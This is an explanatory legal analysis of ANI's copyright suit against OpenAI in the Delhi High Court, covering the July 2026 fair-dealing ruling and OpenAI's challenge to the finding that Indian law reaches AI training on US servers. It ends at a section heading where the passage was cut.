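# OpenAI's challenge to the Delhi High Court finding that Indian copyright law covers AI training abroad

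## What is the dispute between ANI and OpenAI about?

In July 2026 a judge of the Delhi High Court provisionally held that India's copyright law could apply to the training of ChatGPT on articles from the Indian news agency ANI, even though the training took place on servers in the United States. Reuters' *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, asked the court to overturn that finding in a filing of 21 November 2026, and that the hearing was due on 5 December. Most of the July ruling favoured OpenAI. The judge took the provisional view that the training was fair dealing, a use that Indian law permits without the copyright owner's consent, and he refused ANI's request for a temporary order.

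### The parties and the two claims

ANI, short for Asian News International, sells news to other news organisations. It has more than 100 bureaus in India and abroad, and its products include television feeds, radio audio, and wire copy for newspapers, magazines and websites, according to the law firm CMS's case tracker (2026). ANI's text therefore appears on its subscribers' sites as well as its own, aninews.in, so a company that stops copying from aninews.in can still pick up ANI's articles elsewhere.

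Reuters, which broke the story of the November filing, owns 26% of ANI. It has said it is not involved in ANI's business practices or operations. Its report quotes OpenAI's words from the filing, but anyone who relies on the report for the filing's contents is relying on a part-owner of the plaintiff.

India is one of OpenAI's biggest markets by number of users. Early in the case, in January 2025, the company told the court that it had "no office or permanent establishment in India" and that the servers holding its training data were abroad, as reported in Deccan Herald's *OpenAI tells India court ChatGPT data removal will breach US legal obligations*.

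On 3 October 2024, ANI offered OpenAI a licence to its digital content for $7.5 million. OpenAI did not accept, and ANI sued the following month. It asked for Rs 20 million in damages (less than $250,000 at the time), as Storyboard18 reported, and for an order stopping OpenAI from using ANI's work during the case.

ANI's suit alleges two kinds of copyright infringement, which Justice Amit Bansal named in the Delhi High Court's July judgment, *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026). The training claim is that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying and storing ANI's articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. The output claim, which the judgment also calls the reproduction claim, is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce those articles. For example, ANI says ChatGPT gave users a version of its interview with the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra, which ANI conducted in Hindi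 and translated into English.

Either claim could succeed without the other. For example, if a company copied a million articles to build a model that never repeated a line of them, a publisher would have only the training claim. The output claim concerns something that happened in India, because ANI entered its prompts and received the answers in Delhi, whereas the training claim concerns work done mostly outside India, or entirely outside it according to OpenAI.

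ANI had a further grievance, that ChatGPT attributed invented news stories to it, which Reuters' *OpenAI sued for unsanctioned content use in AI training* (2024) described when the case began. That is a complaint about reputation more than copying, and it does not appear among the four issues that Justice Bansal set out at the first hearing, on 19 November 2024. His order of that day, the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024), lists them. In plainer words they are:

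1. Does storing ANI's articles to train ChatGPT infringe its copyright?
2. Does using them to generate answers for users infringe it?
3. Does OpenAI's use qualify as "fair use" under section 52 of the Copyright Act?
4. Do Indian courts have jurisdiction over the suit, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States?

The judge later explained that issue 3 should read "fair dealing", the phrase in the Indian statute, rather than "fair use", the American term. Issue 4 contains two separate questions, and OpenAI's November challenge is about only one of them.

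Lawyers for both sides told the judge that no Indian court had ruled on these points. He appointed two independent experts (*amici curiae*) to assist the court: Adarsh Ramanujan, a practising lawyer, and Arul George Scaria, a professor at the National Law School of India University. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), describes the eventual ruling as the first in which an Indian court examined how territorial principles apply to cross-border AI training.

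### How a web article becomes training data

The argument about place concerns particular steps. Justice Bansal described these steps using the parties' submissions, the amici and general knowledge. The description covers language models in general and does not trace what happened to any one ANI article.

A large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. To learn this, it needs hundreds of billions of words of text, most of which developers take from the web. Suppose ANI publishes a report on a cricket match. A crawler, a program that automatically requests and saves web pages, requests the page from the web server and receives it, roughly as a reader's browser does. The crawler then saves a copy, which the developer stores with text from books, blogs and other sites. Some developers also use ready-made collections of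 crawled pages, such as Common Crawl, in which case somebody else made the original request.

Automated tools then filter the documents. Some score each document for quality, often by comparing it with books and reputable websites, and others remove toxic material. A routine news report would presumably pass. Software then cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each token an identifying number, and converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents some of its meaning.

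Training begins only after that. The training program gives the model part of a sentence from the cricket report, such as "India won the toss and chose to", and the model predicts what follows. The program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction a little better. It repeats this across the whole collection. The developer then trains the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text.

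The training process leaves a stored collection of text and a trained model. The training claim is about copying and storing the text. The question of memorisation is whether the model also holds ANI's sentences in a form that lets ChatGPT reproduce them. ANI contends that its works are "permanently stored in the memory of ChatGPT", while Justice Bansal was not satisfied, on the material before him, that any of the answers ANI complained of came from memorised text.

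He thought they came from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches outside material when a user asks a question and bases its answer on that material. If someone asks ChatGPT about last night's match, a model whose training ended months ago has no information about it, but a search can find this morning's report and the model can answer from that without having been trained on it. RAG is therefore relevant to the output claim but does little to help a court decide whether the earlier copying for training was lawful.

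The difference also affects what blocking can achieve. OpenAI told the court that it had put aninews.in on an internal blocklist in October 2024, though Reuters described emails from its lawyers that gave the date as September. For RAG, a block takes effect at once, since each answer depends on a fresh fetch. For training, it keeps the site out of future models but doesn't affect copies already made. ANI also objected that OpenAI could still collect its articles from subscribers' websites. The judge replied that the subscribers could block OpenAI too, and that if they had not, they might have commercial reasons.

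### The power to hear a case and the reach of a law

ANI owns a separate copyright in its cricket report in each country that protects it, including India and the United States. Each country's statute sets its own prohibitions and exceptions. Treaties oblige most countries to protect foreign works but leave much of the detail to national law. The same copying can therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, so a publisher who complains of it normally has to say where it happened.

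This raises two questions that people easily confuse, partly because lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for both. The first is about the court's jurisdiction, which is its power to hear a dispute between particular parties. The second is about the statute's territorial reach, which is whether a country's copyright law governs an act, given where the act took place.

Suppose a Delhi shopkeeper goes to Texas, has a thousand posters of a Delhi photographer's photograph printed there, and sells them all in Texas. The photographer sues him in Delhi. The court has jurisdiction because both of them live in the city. But she is asking it to find that printing posters in Texas broke India's Copyright Act. If the Act covers only what people do in India, her claim fails even though the court has jurisdiction over him. She may have a good, separate claim under American law.

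Justice Bansal had several possible grounds for the court's jurisdiction over OpenAI. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act lets an owner sue where it carries on business, and ANI's registered office is in Delhi. OpenAI also offers its services to users in Delhi, and the answers ANI complained of appeared there. OpenAI had argued, among other things, that under ChatGPT's terms of use, disputes go to the courts of San Francisco. ANI replied that copyright infringement does not depend on any contract between OpenAI and its users.

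Much of the early argument was about whether Indian courts could hear the case. Chaturvedi, Kalra and Vengattil, reporting for Reuters in January 2025, described two precedents. In one, an Indian author sued the messaging service Telegram over leaked copies of her work, and a Delhi judge ruled that Indian courts could hear the dispute even if the servers were outside India. OpenAI cited the other, a 2009 decision, to argue that a website's being accessible in India does not by itself give a court power over its foreign owner. Both precedents are most naturally read as being about the power to hear a case, and neither directly settles whether the Copyright Act governs a copy made in the United States.

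Justice Bansal treated whether Indian copyright law covers training abroad as a separate question, and OpenAI now disputes his provisional finding that it does. Reuters presents the case as a test of whether publishers can sue where people use chatbots or only where companies build them. For the training claim, the practical result may well be the same whether the dispute is about where publishers can sue or what the statute covers. But OpenAI could win on the reach of the statute and still face the output claim in Delhi.

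### What the July ruling settles, and who can change it

The July ruling was on ANI's application for an interim injunction, a temporary order restraining a party until the case is over. It did not decide the suit. Courts can grant such orders because trials are slow and a party may suffer harm before the trial ends. But a judge must decide whether to grant an injunction before hearing the full evidence, and might restrain someone who later turns out to have done nothing wrong.

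An applicant in India therefore has to show three things: a *prima facie* case (one that looks sound on a first examination), a balance of convenience in its favour (refusing the order would do more damage than granting it), and irreparable injury (harm that money could not later put right). Justice Bansal found against ANI on all three. On irreparable injury, he reasoned that ANI had offered to license its content for $7.5 million, so money could compensate it if it won. He also gave weight to the public interest, including that of ChatGPT's millions of Indian users.

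All the judge's copyright findings are prima facie, meaning they are provisional and do not bind the trial. He wrote that his observations would have "no bearing on the final outcome of the suit". After a trial, with evidence on where and how OpenAI collected the articles, a court could reverse either the fair dealing finding, which helps OpenAI, or the territorial finding, which does not.

An appeal can also change them sooner. In the Delhi High Court, a single judge, here Justice Bansal, first decides a matter like this. Appeals go to a Division Bench, a panel of two judges of the same court. ANI appealed against the refusal of the injunction, and Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora took up the appeal, as Srivastava (2026) reported in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*. OpenAI's filing came two months later.

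### Timeline

- **18–19 November 2024.** ANI's court submission carries the first date. The next day the court holds its first hearing, frames the four issues and appoints the two amici.
- **January 2025.** OpenAI argues that the suit lies beyond the jurisdiction of Indian courts.
- **4 July 2025.** The court lets six outside bodies intervene, on the legal issues only. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry broadly support ANI. The start-up Flux Labs AI and two think tanks, IGAP Project and the Broadband India Forum, broadly support OpenAI.
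- **27 March 2026.** Argument ends and Justice Bansal reserves judgment. His judgment lists 21 dates of argument since February 2025; CMS counts 32 hearings in all.
- **24 July 2026.** He refuses the interim injunction and makes the provisional finding about training abroad.
- **September 2026.** ANI's appeal, which Business Standard's *Delhi HC to hear ANI's copyright appeal against OpenAI on September 14* (2026) had announced for the 14th, comes before the Division Bench on the 15th. The judges ask OpenAI to respond and set 5 December as the next date.
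- **21 November 2026.** OpenAI files its challenge to the finding that Indian copyright law could reach the training.

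## Why did the judge hold that training on ANI's articles was fair dealing?

Justice Bansal first found against OpenAI on whether storing works for training falls within the copyright owner's rights. Section 14(a)(i) of the Copyright Act gives the owner of a literary work the exclusive right to reproduce it, which since 1994 has included "the storing of it in any medium by electronic means". At paragraph 149 of the Delhi High Court judgment, he held that this right covers temporary as well as permanent storage, and that the reason for storing a work does not affect whether the storage infringes. OpenAI admitted that it stored ANI's works at least temporarily during training. If Indian law applied, OpenAI therefore needed either a licence or a provision that excused the copying.

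OpenAI had tried to keep the case from reaching the fair dealing question. It described the stored text as an intermediate copy, which no human reads and from which the model learns only grammar, syntax and linguistic patterns. Professor Scaria, one of the two amici, argued that the Act gives owners no separate right over storage. The other amicus, Adarsh Ramanujan, argued that a single act of storage fell within the owner's rights even if the developer deleted the text after training, and the judge agreed with him (para 169). This finding matters beyond ANI's case because every developer who builds a training set has to store the text.

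The excuse came from section 52, which lists acts that do not infringe. Section 52(1)(a) covers fair dealing with a work for any of these purposes:

- "private or personal use, including research";
- criticism or review;
- reporting current events and current affairs.

OpenAI claimed that its purpose was private use, including research. The judge asked whether that was one of the permitted purposes (the purpose test) and then whether the dealing was fair (the fairness test).

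The judge held that section 52 defines the rights of users and deserves a "broad and liberal interpretation" (para 167). ANI had wanted him to read it narrowly, as an exception to the owner's rights. He drew on earlier Delhi decisions and on *CCH Canadian*, a 2004 judgment in which the Supreme Court of Canada called fair dealing a "user's right". Michael Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, argues that the Indian finding rests largely on that case.

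### A business, a closed server and a machine that does research

ANI's simplest objection was that OpenAI copies for profit. Justice Bansal rejected it because five other provisions of section 52(1) expressly require a non-commercial user or use, such as the one that lets a non-commercial public library store digital copies for preservation. Section 52(1)(a) has no such requirement, so he declined to add one (paras 176–179). He also pointed out that book reviewers and news agencies get paid and can still rely on the provisions for review and for reporting current events. ANI is itself a news agency, so a general ban on commercial fair dealing could have worked against it.

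Justice Bansal distinguished two precedents that seemed to help ANI. In *Jiwan Publishing House*, the defendants published old school examination papers and claimed the legal protection for private study. In *TIPS Industries v. Wynk Music*, a streaming service relied on its customers' private listening. Both defences failed, but Justice Bansal reasoned that those businesses had supplied the copied works to other people, whereas OpenAI kept its training text to itself (para 189). His answer on commercial use therefore depends a good deal on what "private" means.

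Ramanujan argued that "private" and "personal" take their meaning from each other, so the phrase covers individuals but not corporations. The judge preferred dictionary definitions of "private" that extend to a group or company. He reasoned that Parliament would have had no reason to use both words if they meant the same thing (para 209). OpenAI held the articles in a closed space where the public could not read or download them, and he considered that use "purely private" (para 211).

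The judge found support in *Academy of General Education v. B. Malini Mallya*, a Supreme Court case about an educational institution that staged a ballet. He said the Supreme Court had held that such a performance was private use. But in the passage he quoted, the Court said only that the institution could invoke section 52(1)(a), and that the injunction would not apply if a performance came within that section. The passage is good authority for letting an organisation use the defence, but it doesn't settle when its use is private. Ramanujan had also objected that the Supreme Court made these remarks *sub silentio* (without examining the point).

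The judge again started from a dictionary definition, this time of research as "to study or investigate carefully". He observed that research normally takes place in private before anyone publishes a result, as when an academic reads before writing a book (para 214). Because training involves analysing stored text, he considered it a form of research that generates knowledge and advances AI.

Parliament last amended the clause in 2012 and plainly wasn't thinking of language models. Justice Bansal therefore applied the doctrine of updating construction, under which courts read an old statute in the light of later technology. India's Supreme Court had used the doctrine to admit a typewriter expert's evidence under an 1872 Act, drafted when typewriters were almost unknown. Justice Bansal added the example of a robot replacing a human teacher, and said that denying the robot the copyright exception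 for teaching would be "regressive" (para 218).

### The dispute over "private use"

Andres Guadamuz knows of no earlier court that had treated AI training as private use. In *Llama in India*, on his copyright blog TechnoLlama, he calls the approach astute for a country with no exception for text and data mining (the computer analysis of large collections of material). He agrees with the judge that the use is private because OpenAI never distributes the copies. Scaria had made a similar argument in court. SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) welcomes the result on policy grounds, because researchers and developers get more freedom and less legal uncertainty if it doesn't matter whether they are commercial.

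Before the ruling, Ramanujan objected that OpenAI's use is not private, even if its process is, because the training exists to produce answers for the public. In Bar and Bench's *Has “private use” become an AI safe harbour?*, Chaitanya Kumar Verma, an in-house lawyer for a venture capital fund, develops this criticism, writing that nobody would call a restaurant's dinner for 10,000 customers a private dinner. He also notes that Parliament replaced "private study" with "private use" in the clause in 1994 because a narrow reading might lead to harassment of the public. To Verma, this suggests concern for ordinary people making casual copies, and he reads the addition of "personal" in 2012 the same way. He argues that the judge's reading lets companies copy whatever they like provided they don't share it.

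Verma answers the judge's point about redundant words by suggesting that "personal" use means use for yourself and "private" use means use in your own private space. But a company's closed server seems similar to a private space, so that definition may help OpenAI. The restaurant comparison also has a weakness, because diners receive the food, while ChatGPT's users, on the judge's provisional findings, do not receive the articles. A law firm that copies cases for its files and sells advice based on them might be a closer comparison. A company that keeps its copies private must still pass the fairness test.

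The law firm comparison comes from *CCH Canadian*, where the Supreme Court of Canada held that lawyers who work for profit can be doing research. However, the Canadian statute lists "research" and "private study" as separate purposes, and the Canadian court said explicitly that research need not be private. In the Indian clause, "research" comes after "including", which can be read as making it one kind of private or personal use. The Indian Music Industry, which intervened on ANI's side, argued that "including" narrows the clause. Justice Bansal treated the two countries' provisions as equivalent (para 180) and did not discuss the difference in wording. This looks like the most vulnerable part of the fair dealing finding. If an appeal court takes the narrower view, calling training "research" will not be enough, and OpenAI will have to show that a company's internal copying for a public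 product is private.

SCC Online's *Who Owns the Harvest?* (2026) goes further than Verma and contends that section 52 currently permits no commercial AI training. That is hard to reconcile with clause (a), which doesn't include the word "non-commercial". The omission doesn't create the same difficulty for the argument about "private".

### Why ANI's examples of copying failed

The judge decided the output claim before fair dealing, and his finding on fairness relies on that decision. ANI had put nine examples of ChatGPT's answers in its plaint (the document that sets out its case). The articles behind the examples he listed dated from 9 August to 30 September 2024. The models then available to ANI were GPT-4, for which OpenAI had stopped collecting training data in April 2022, and GPT-4o, for which it had stopped in April 2024. Because the models could not have memorised articles written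 after those dates, he attributed the answers to retrieval from ANI's website (para 84).

This rebutted ANI's evidence of memorisation, but the models might still have memorised older articles. ANI might have done better to switch off web search and test ChatGPT on stories from before the cut-off dates. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich case that ANI cited, the claimant had excluded online search and still obtained song lyrics.

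Justice Bansal next considered whether the retrieved answers copied too much. ANI relied mainly on its interview with Neeraj Chopra's mother. It asked ChatGPT what she had told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist, and ChatGPT replied largely in different words, with added commentary. ANI then asked for "exactly what she said" and received a quotation. Justice Bansal applied *R.G. Anand*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, which he took to require a comparison of whole works. ANI's article was much longer than the extract in its plaint, and ChatGPT had not reproduced the rest. His provisional view was also that the mother owned the copyright in the quoted words (para 106).

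The quotation was in ANI's English translation. The judge held that she also owned the right to translate her words and that ANI had shown no assignment of it. But he did not separately consider whether ANI's English wording had its own copyright, as translations often do. ANI could raise this at trial, although one quotation might still be too little to count as substantial copying.

He also called the follow-up request an adversarial prompt, meaning an input designed to manipulate a model's output. The second part of SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* objects that this applies the term too broadly, since it normally refers to getting round a chatbot's safeguards. The objection seems right, because someone who wants an accurate quotation would naturally ask for the exact words. But the label did not decide the case, because he found no substantial copying even with the prompt.

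In another example, ANI asked ChatGPT for the latest updates from ANI's site. ChatGPT listed four items, each one sentence long, including a politician getting bail and a metro project being approved in Bangalore. The judge compared them with ANI's headlines and found the wording substantially different. The overlap in facts did not help ANI, because copyright in news protects how a story is expressed, and anyone may report the facts (para 97). The judge did not examine the remaining examples, which ANI had not addressed in oral argument. ANI had also not answered a note from OpenAI disputing the similarity in all nine examples.

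### Was the copying fair?

The Act does not define "fair", and Indian courts have used several tests. Both amici rejected the four-factor test in the American fair use statute. Justice Bansal formulated three factors for this case alone (para 236): whether OpenAI used the articles only for training, whether the use would compete with ANI or harm its legitimate interests, and whether ChatGPT serves the public interest. He considered these factors broadly consistent with Article 9 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Article 9 allows exceptions that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

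The judge found that OpenAI had used the articles only for training, relying partly on OpenAI's own documents and partly on ANI's failure to produce an example of any other use (paras 242–243). That failure is weak evidence, because a publisher can hardly know what an AI company does with files on the company's servers. The passage he quoted from *CCH Canadian* also puts the burden of proving fairness on the defendant. His approach is easier to understand at the interim stage, where ANI was the applicant. If an Indian trial court follows the Canadian rule on burden of proof, OpenAI may have to produce more evidence.

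In considering competition, the judge contrasted ANI's business of reporting and selling news with ChatGPT's many functions. He said that for news, ChatGPT offers summaries or snippets that refer to the source and don't replace ANI's articles. ANI had presented no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue (para 250). He quoted *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which an American judge compared authors' fears about AI-generated competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

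Verma objects that this reintroduces American fair use reasoning after the judge declined to adopt the American test. His more serious objection concerns licences. ANI told the court that OpenAI had signed agreements with the Financial Times, the Associated Press and Condé Nast. If publishers can sell this kind of access, a developer who takes ANI's articles for free may be depriving it of a sale, even if no reader leaves ANI for ChatGPT. OpenAI's supporters could reply that this argument is circular, because ANI loses a fee only if the law entitles it to charge one, which is the question in dispute. That is a fair reply, but an existing market for licences surely bears on what counts as "normal exploitation" under the treaty, and the judge did not address that market when discussing harm to ANI.

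The judge found the public interest easier to establish, citing education, scientific research, translation and tools for people with disabilities (para 252). SpicyIP generally favours the ruling but points out that many of these benefits depend on ChatGPT having a free version. It suggests that if a few companies come to dominate the market, policymakers may have to consider requiring free access or open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

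### Why he refused the injunction

After finding ANI's case inadequate, Justice Bansal weighed the harm an injunction might do against the harm of refusing one. ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers from its site but had not (para 262). The $7.5 million licence offer meant that money could compensate ANI, but he thought money might not make up for the disruption to OpenAI. He also believed that an injunction would harm the development of Indian language models, because buying licences from many sources would make such a model "economically unviable" (para 268). He gave no figures, and OpenAI's agreements with other publishers suggest that a large company can afford at least some licences.

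The judge considered ANI's failure to block crawlers when he weighed the need for an urgent order, and did not make it part of the definition of fair dealing. Verma therefore overstates the point in complaining that it imports a European system in which owners must opt out of copying, when Indian law requires the copier to ask permission. Verma's objection about the licence offer is stronger. News agencies live by selling licences, so almost any agency can put a price on its work. If a price is enough to show that damages would be an adequate remedy, agencies will rarely get an interim injunction against an AI developer, however strong their claim, and will have to wait for the end of a trial.

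### What the ruling left open

The ruling leaves several questions for the trial or for other cases:

- Whether OpenAI's models have memorised any of ANI's articles. The judge called this a disputed question that needs evidence (para 124).
- Whether answers produced by retrieval can infringe. ANI had not included this in its plaint (para 84). He found only that the answers before him were not substantially similar to ANI's articles, so a chatbot that fetched an article and reproduced most of it would raise a different case.
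- Whether ANI owns the copyright in each article it relies on (para 70).
- Whether fair dealing protects training on pirated copies, or on articles taken from behind a paywall.

Commentators disagree about whether the ruling covers pirated and paywalled material. ANI had argued that section 52(1)(a) protects electronic storage only if the stored copy is "not itself an infringing copy", a phrase from the clause's explanation. Justice Bansal held that the phrase applies only to computer programs (para 201). Otherwise, he said, a researcher could photocopy a page of a library book but could not scan it. SpicyIP concludes that fair dealing under this clause does not require lawful access, and welcomes this because it helps people who cannot afford paywalled research. Guadamuz, on TechnoLlama, understands the ruling to protect only copies that a developer made legitimately, without using pirate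 libraries or circumventing paywalls.

The judge's reading of the text favours SpicyIP's view. But he also noted that *Bartz* had treated pirated books differently from lawfully acquired ones, and that OpenAI had taken ANI's articles from freely available pages (paras 199–200). He therefore did not need to decide whether training on pirated copies would be fair, and a later court could hold that it is unfair while accepting that training is a permitted purpose.

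## Why did the judge hold that Indian law could apply to training on American servers?

Justice Bansal first addressed OpenAI's territorial objection, because he could not decide the other issues if his court had no power over the suit (Delhi High Court judgment, paras 36 to 55). He asked whether the court could hear the suit and, separately, whether the Copyright Act would apply to training that "according to Open AI" takes place on servers outside India (para 44). He found that he could hear the suit and that OpenAI's argument about the reach of the Act was untenable.

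### The court's power to hear the suit

Most people who sue in India choose their court under section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets them sue where the defendant lives or does business, or where the cause of action (the set of facts behind the claim) wholly or partly arose. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act also lets copyright owners sue where they themselves live or do business. The Supreme Court of India explained in *Exphar SA v. Eupharma Laboratories* (2004) that Parliament added this option because a parliamentary committee had reported in 1956 that many authors did not sue when the right court was too far from home. Section 62(2) therefore helps an owner choose between Indian courts, and it does not specify where the infringement must have happened.

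The judge held that ANI's Delhi office, which OpenAI did not dispute, was enough to satisfy section 62(2) (para 45). The judge also found jurisdiction under section 20 because OpenAI had users in Delhi and ANI received the answers there (paras 46–48).

SpicyIP accepts the finding under section 62(2) but criticises the one under section 20, warning that claimants could pick a favourable court just by typing prompts into a chatbot there. The Delhi High Court's earlier decision in *Banyan Tree Holding v. A. Murali Krishna Reddy* (2009) gives this concern some support. A Singapore hotel company sued a Hyderabad developer in Delhi for using its name, although neither did business in the city. The judges held that in such a case the claimant must show that the defendant targeted customers in the court's area and did business with them. They added that a single "trap transaction", a purchase the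 claimant sets up to create evidence, does not meet this test.

ANI's examples look rather like trap transactions because ANI entered the prompts itself. But Justice Bansal could rely without them on OpenAI's targeting of users in Delhi, which he recorded as an admitted fact. The test in *Banyan Tree* is also for claimants who have no business in the court's area, and ANI has its head office in Delhi. SpicyIP's concern would matter more if a publisher with no presence in Delhi sued there because it liked the court's record.

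OpenAI used the San Francisco clause in ChatGPT's terms of use only against the output claim. The argument has some logic there, because ANI was itself a ChatGPT user when it entered the prompts. ANI answered that a contract cannot take away remedies that a statute provides. The judge upheld his jurisdiction without discussing the terms. ANI's position seems better, because its complaint about an answer that copies its article would be the same if someone else had typed the prompt.

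### A chain that begins in India

None of this determined whether the Copyright Act covered the training. OpenAI argued that ANI had combined two causes of action in one suit and had to justify each. Even if the answers appeared in Delhi, the company said, the training took place abroad on data stored abroad, and Parliament did not intend the Act to apply there.

The two amici agreed that the court could hear the suit but disagreed about whether the Act covered the training. Professor Scaria sided with OpenAI, arguing that the entire training process occurs outside India and does not fall under Indian law just because OpenAI accesses data from India. He pointed out that in the British case *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty had not pressed its training claim because the training took place outside the United Kingdom. Ramanujan argued for a "holistic" view, in which training necessarily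 involves accessing and transmitting data from India before storing it overseas (para 41.2).

Nearly all the arguments that the judgment attributes to ANI on this issue concern the court's power to hear the case. When ANI said that the location of OpenAI's servers was "of no consequence", it was discussing section 62(2). The three industry bodies supporting ANI likewise argued about where ANI could sue. The judge's reasoning on the reach of the Act closely follows Ramanujan's.

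In paragraph 51, Justice Bansal described storage on American servers as "a terminal step in the chain of events", which begins with access to the works from India and continues with their transmission abroad. He conceded that the Act "cannot have jurisdiction outside the territory of India", but said that nothing in it requires a court to look only at the last step. If courts did so, he thought, infringers could evade Indian law by moving that step to servers in another country.

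The judge treated the copying as a sequence of steps that took place partly in India. He did not claim that Indian law governs conduct in the United States, so he considered his reasoning consistent with the concession. Whether the reasoning holds depends on which part of the sequence the Act prohibits.

Later in the judgment, the judge found that the infringement, subject to fair dealing, lay in storing ANI's articles (paras 148–149 and 169), which OpenAI says happened in the United States. The earlier steps were access, which copyright may not control, and transmission, which he did not analyse as a separate infringement. He never identified a step taken in India that would infringe the Copyright Act on its own.

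Suppose a woman in Houston orders a cookbook by post from a Delhi bookshop and photocopies it at home. The events begin in Delhi, and without the bookshop's parcel there would be no photocopy. Most people would still say that she copied it in Houston and that American law decides whether she was allowed to. If the chain-of-events reasoning applies to her, it applies to almost any copying abroad of a work that came from India. If it doesn't, the judge needed to explain how OpenAI's case differs, and did not do so in paragraph 51.

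The chain also may not begin in India. SpicyIP objects that OpenAI accessed the works online, not "from India" as such. A news agency in Delhi can deliver its web pages from servers in Singapore or Virginia, and the judge made no finding here about where ANI's servers were or how each article reached OpenAI. A developer who uses a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl might download an Indian article from one American server to another, long after someone else's crawler fetched it.

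The argument about evasion has force in some situations, such as when an Indian company moves its training to Singapore purely to avoid Indian copyright law and then sells the resulting chatbot in India. But OpenAI is an American company, and the judge cited no evidence that it put its servers in the United States to escape the Indian Act. American copyright law also applies there, so ANI would still have a remedy, though it might have to sue far from home under a law less favourable to it. Developers may still train in the most permissive country and then sell everywhere, which is a serious policy concern, but a court needs support in the Act to address it.

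### Did *Blueberry Books* decide the point?

Justice Bansal relied on two earlier Delhi decisions. Of the two, *Blueberry Books v. Google India* (2016) looks more useful to ANI, because a Division Bench of the Delhi High Court decided it and because Amazon had argued in that case that the Indian Act did not apply to infringements in the United States.

Blueberry, a Delhi publisher of children's books, discovered in 2012 that an app called "Story Time for Kids" contained four of its stories. It sued the app's maker and several companies connected with the app stores. Amazon replied that its store served only customers in the United States and that the app had earned about $25 from just 33 downloads. A single judge removed Amazon from the suit, along with the Indian subsidiaries of Google and of BlackBerry's maker. Blueberry appealed, and the Division Bench restored all three as defendants.

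The bench wrote that it was "undeniable" that the Copyright Act applies territorially (para 17), but held that this did not prevent the court from hearing the case. Blueberry was based in Delhi and Amazon did business there. Those facts gave the court jurisdiction even assuming that no infringement had occurred in India, and Amazon could raise its defences on the merits later (para 19).

Justice Bansal quoted the next passage, citing it as paragraph 27, though it is paragraph 20 in the text on the legal database Indian Kanoon. In it, the bench declined to act on Amazon's "unilateral assertion" about its download restrictions and sales. These matters were contentious, and accepting Amazon's version would have shut Blueberry out before a trial. Justice Bansal wrote, accurately, that the bench "did not uphold" Amazon's contention. AZB & Partners overstate the case when they describe it as a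 rejection of a defence similar to OpenAI's, because the bench refused to accept Amazon's facts and did not decide whether the Act would apply if they were true.

The judgment is unclear about which side relied on the case. Paragraph 49 records that OpenAI cited it to support its argument about the Act's reach, while paragraph 36.4 records that OpenAI called Scaria's reliance on it misplaced. Both may be right, since OpenAI could use the sentence saying that the Act applies territorially while denying that the rest of the decision supported ANI's claim about training.

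ANI can cite *Blueberry Books* for the principle that a court should not dismiss a claim early based only on one side's account of where things happened. The case helps ANI less if the parties agree on where the training took place, as OpenAI says they do. They would then be arguing mainly about law, which a court can decide without waiting for a trial.

### Can a case about Telegram support the finding?

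The other precedent was the Delhi High Court's *Neetu Singh v. Telegram* (2022). Neetu Singh writes books for people preparing for competitive examinations and runs coaching centres. Users of the messaging service Telegram were sharing her books and recorded lectures, sometimes for a fee. When Telegram blocked a channel, another appeared under a nearly identical name. Singh asked the court to make Telegram reveal who was behind the channels. Telegram said that it held the data in Singapore and that Singapore's law did not allow it to disclose it.

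The court ordered disclosure. In the passage that Justice Bansal quoted, it reasoned that copyright owners could not be left "completely remediless" against the people copying their work because Telegram had chosen to put its servers in Singapore. It added that in an age of cloud computing, "conventional concepts of territoriality cannot be strictly applied". Justice Bansal considered this reasoning "fully applicable" to ANI's case (para 53).

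Amit Sibal, who had represented Telegram in the earlier case and now appeared for OpenAI, argued that the earlier case was different because the infringement had happened in Delhi. The decision supports him. The court in that case said the issue was whether it could direct Telegram to disclose the infringers' identities (para 13). It found that the infringement "has happened in Delhi", because people were circulating the works there, and that the infringers were probably in India too (para 26). SpicyIP makes a similar criticism, that the case was about enforcing a procedural order against an intermediary and did not settle whether Indian courts can deal with infringement committed abroad.

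The servers also played a different role in the two cases. In Singh's case, the court assumed that a person in India uploaded a lecture and other people in India watched it, so the Singapore server only stored the file in between. Singh's complaint would have been the same if the server had been in Mumbai. ANI's training claim is about the copy on the American server itself. Justice Bansal noted that Telegram's users had circulated the material within his court's jurisdiction, but the equivalent in ANI's case would be ChatGPT's answers to users in Delhi, which fall under the output claim.

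The fear of leaving an owner without a remedy is also harder to apply here, because ANI knows who OpenAI is, while Singh could not sue people whom only Telegram could identify. One observation in *Neetu Singh* also helps OpenAI. To show that Singapore's law was no excuse for withholding the names, the court noted that international treaties protected Singh's works there as well (para 45(iii)). The same treaties protect an Indian article in the United States.

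One remark in the decision supports Justice Bansal more directly, although he did not quote it. The court said that even if some of the devices and their controllers were outside India, the equipment in India "from which the transmission originates" would be relevant under Indian law (para 45(i)). This is close to the idea that a chain beginning in India has a legal connection with India. However, the court was referring to equipment belonging to infringers who were sending out copies. In ANI's case, the equipment at the start of the chain would be the web server of ANI or one of its subscribers, which was publishing the article lawfully.

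### Tying the training to ChatGPT's answers

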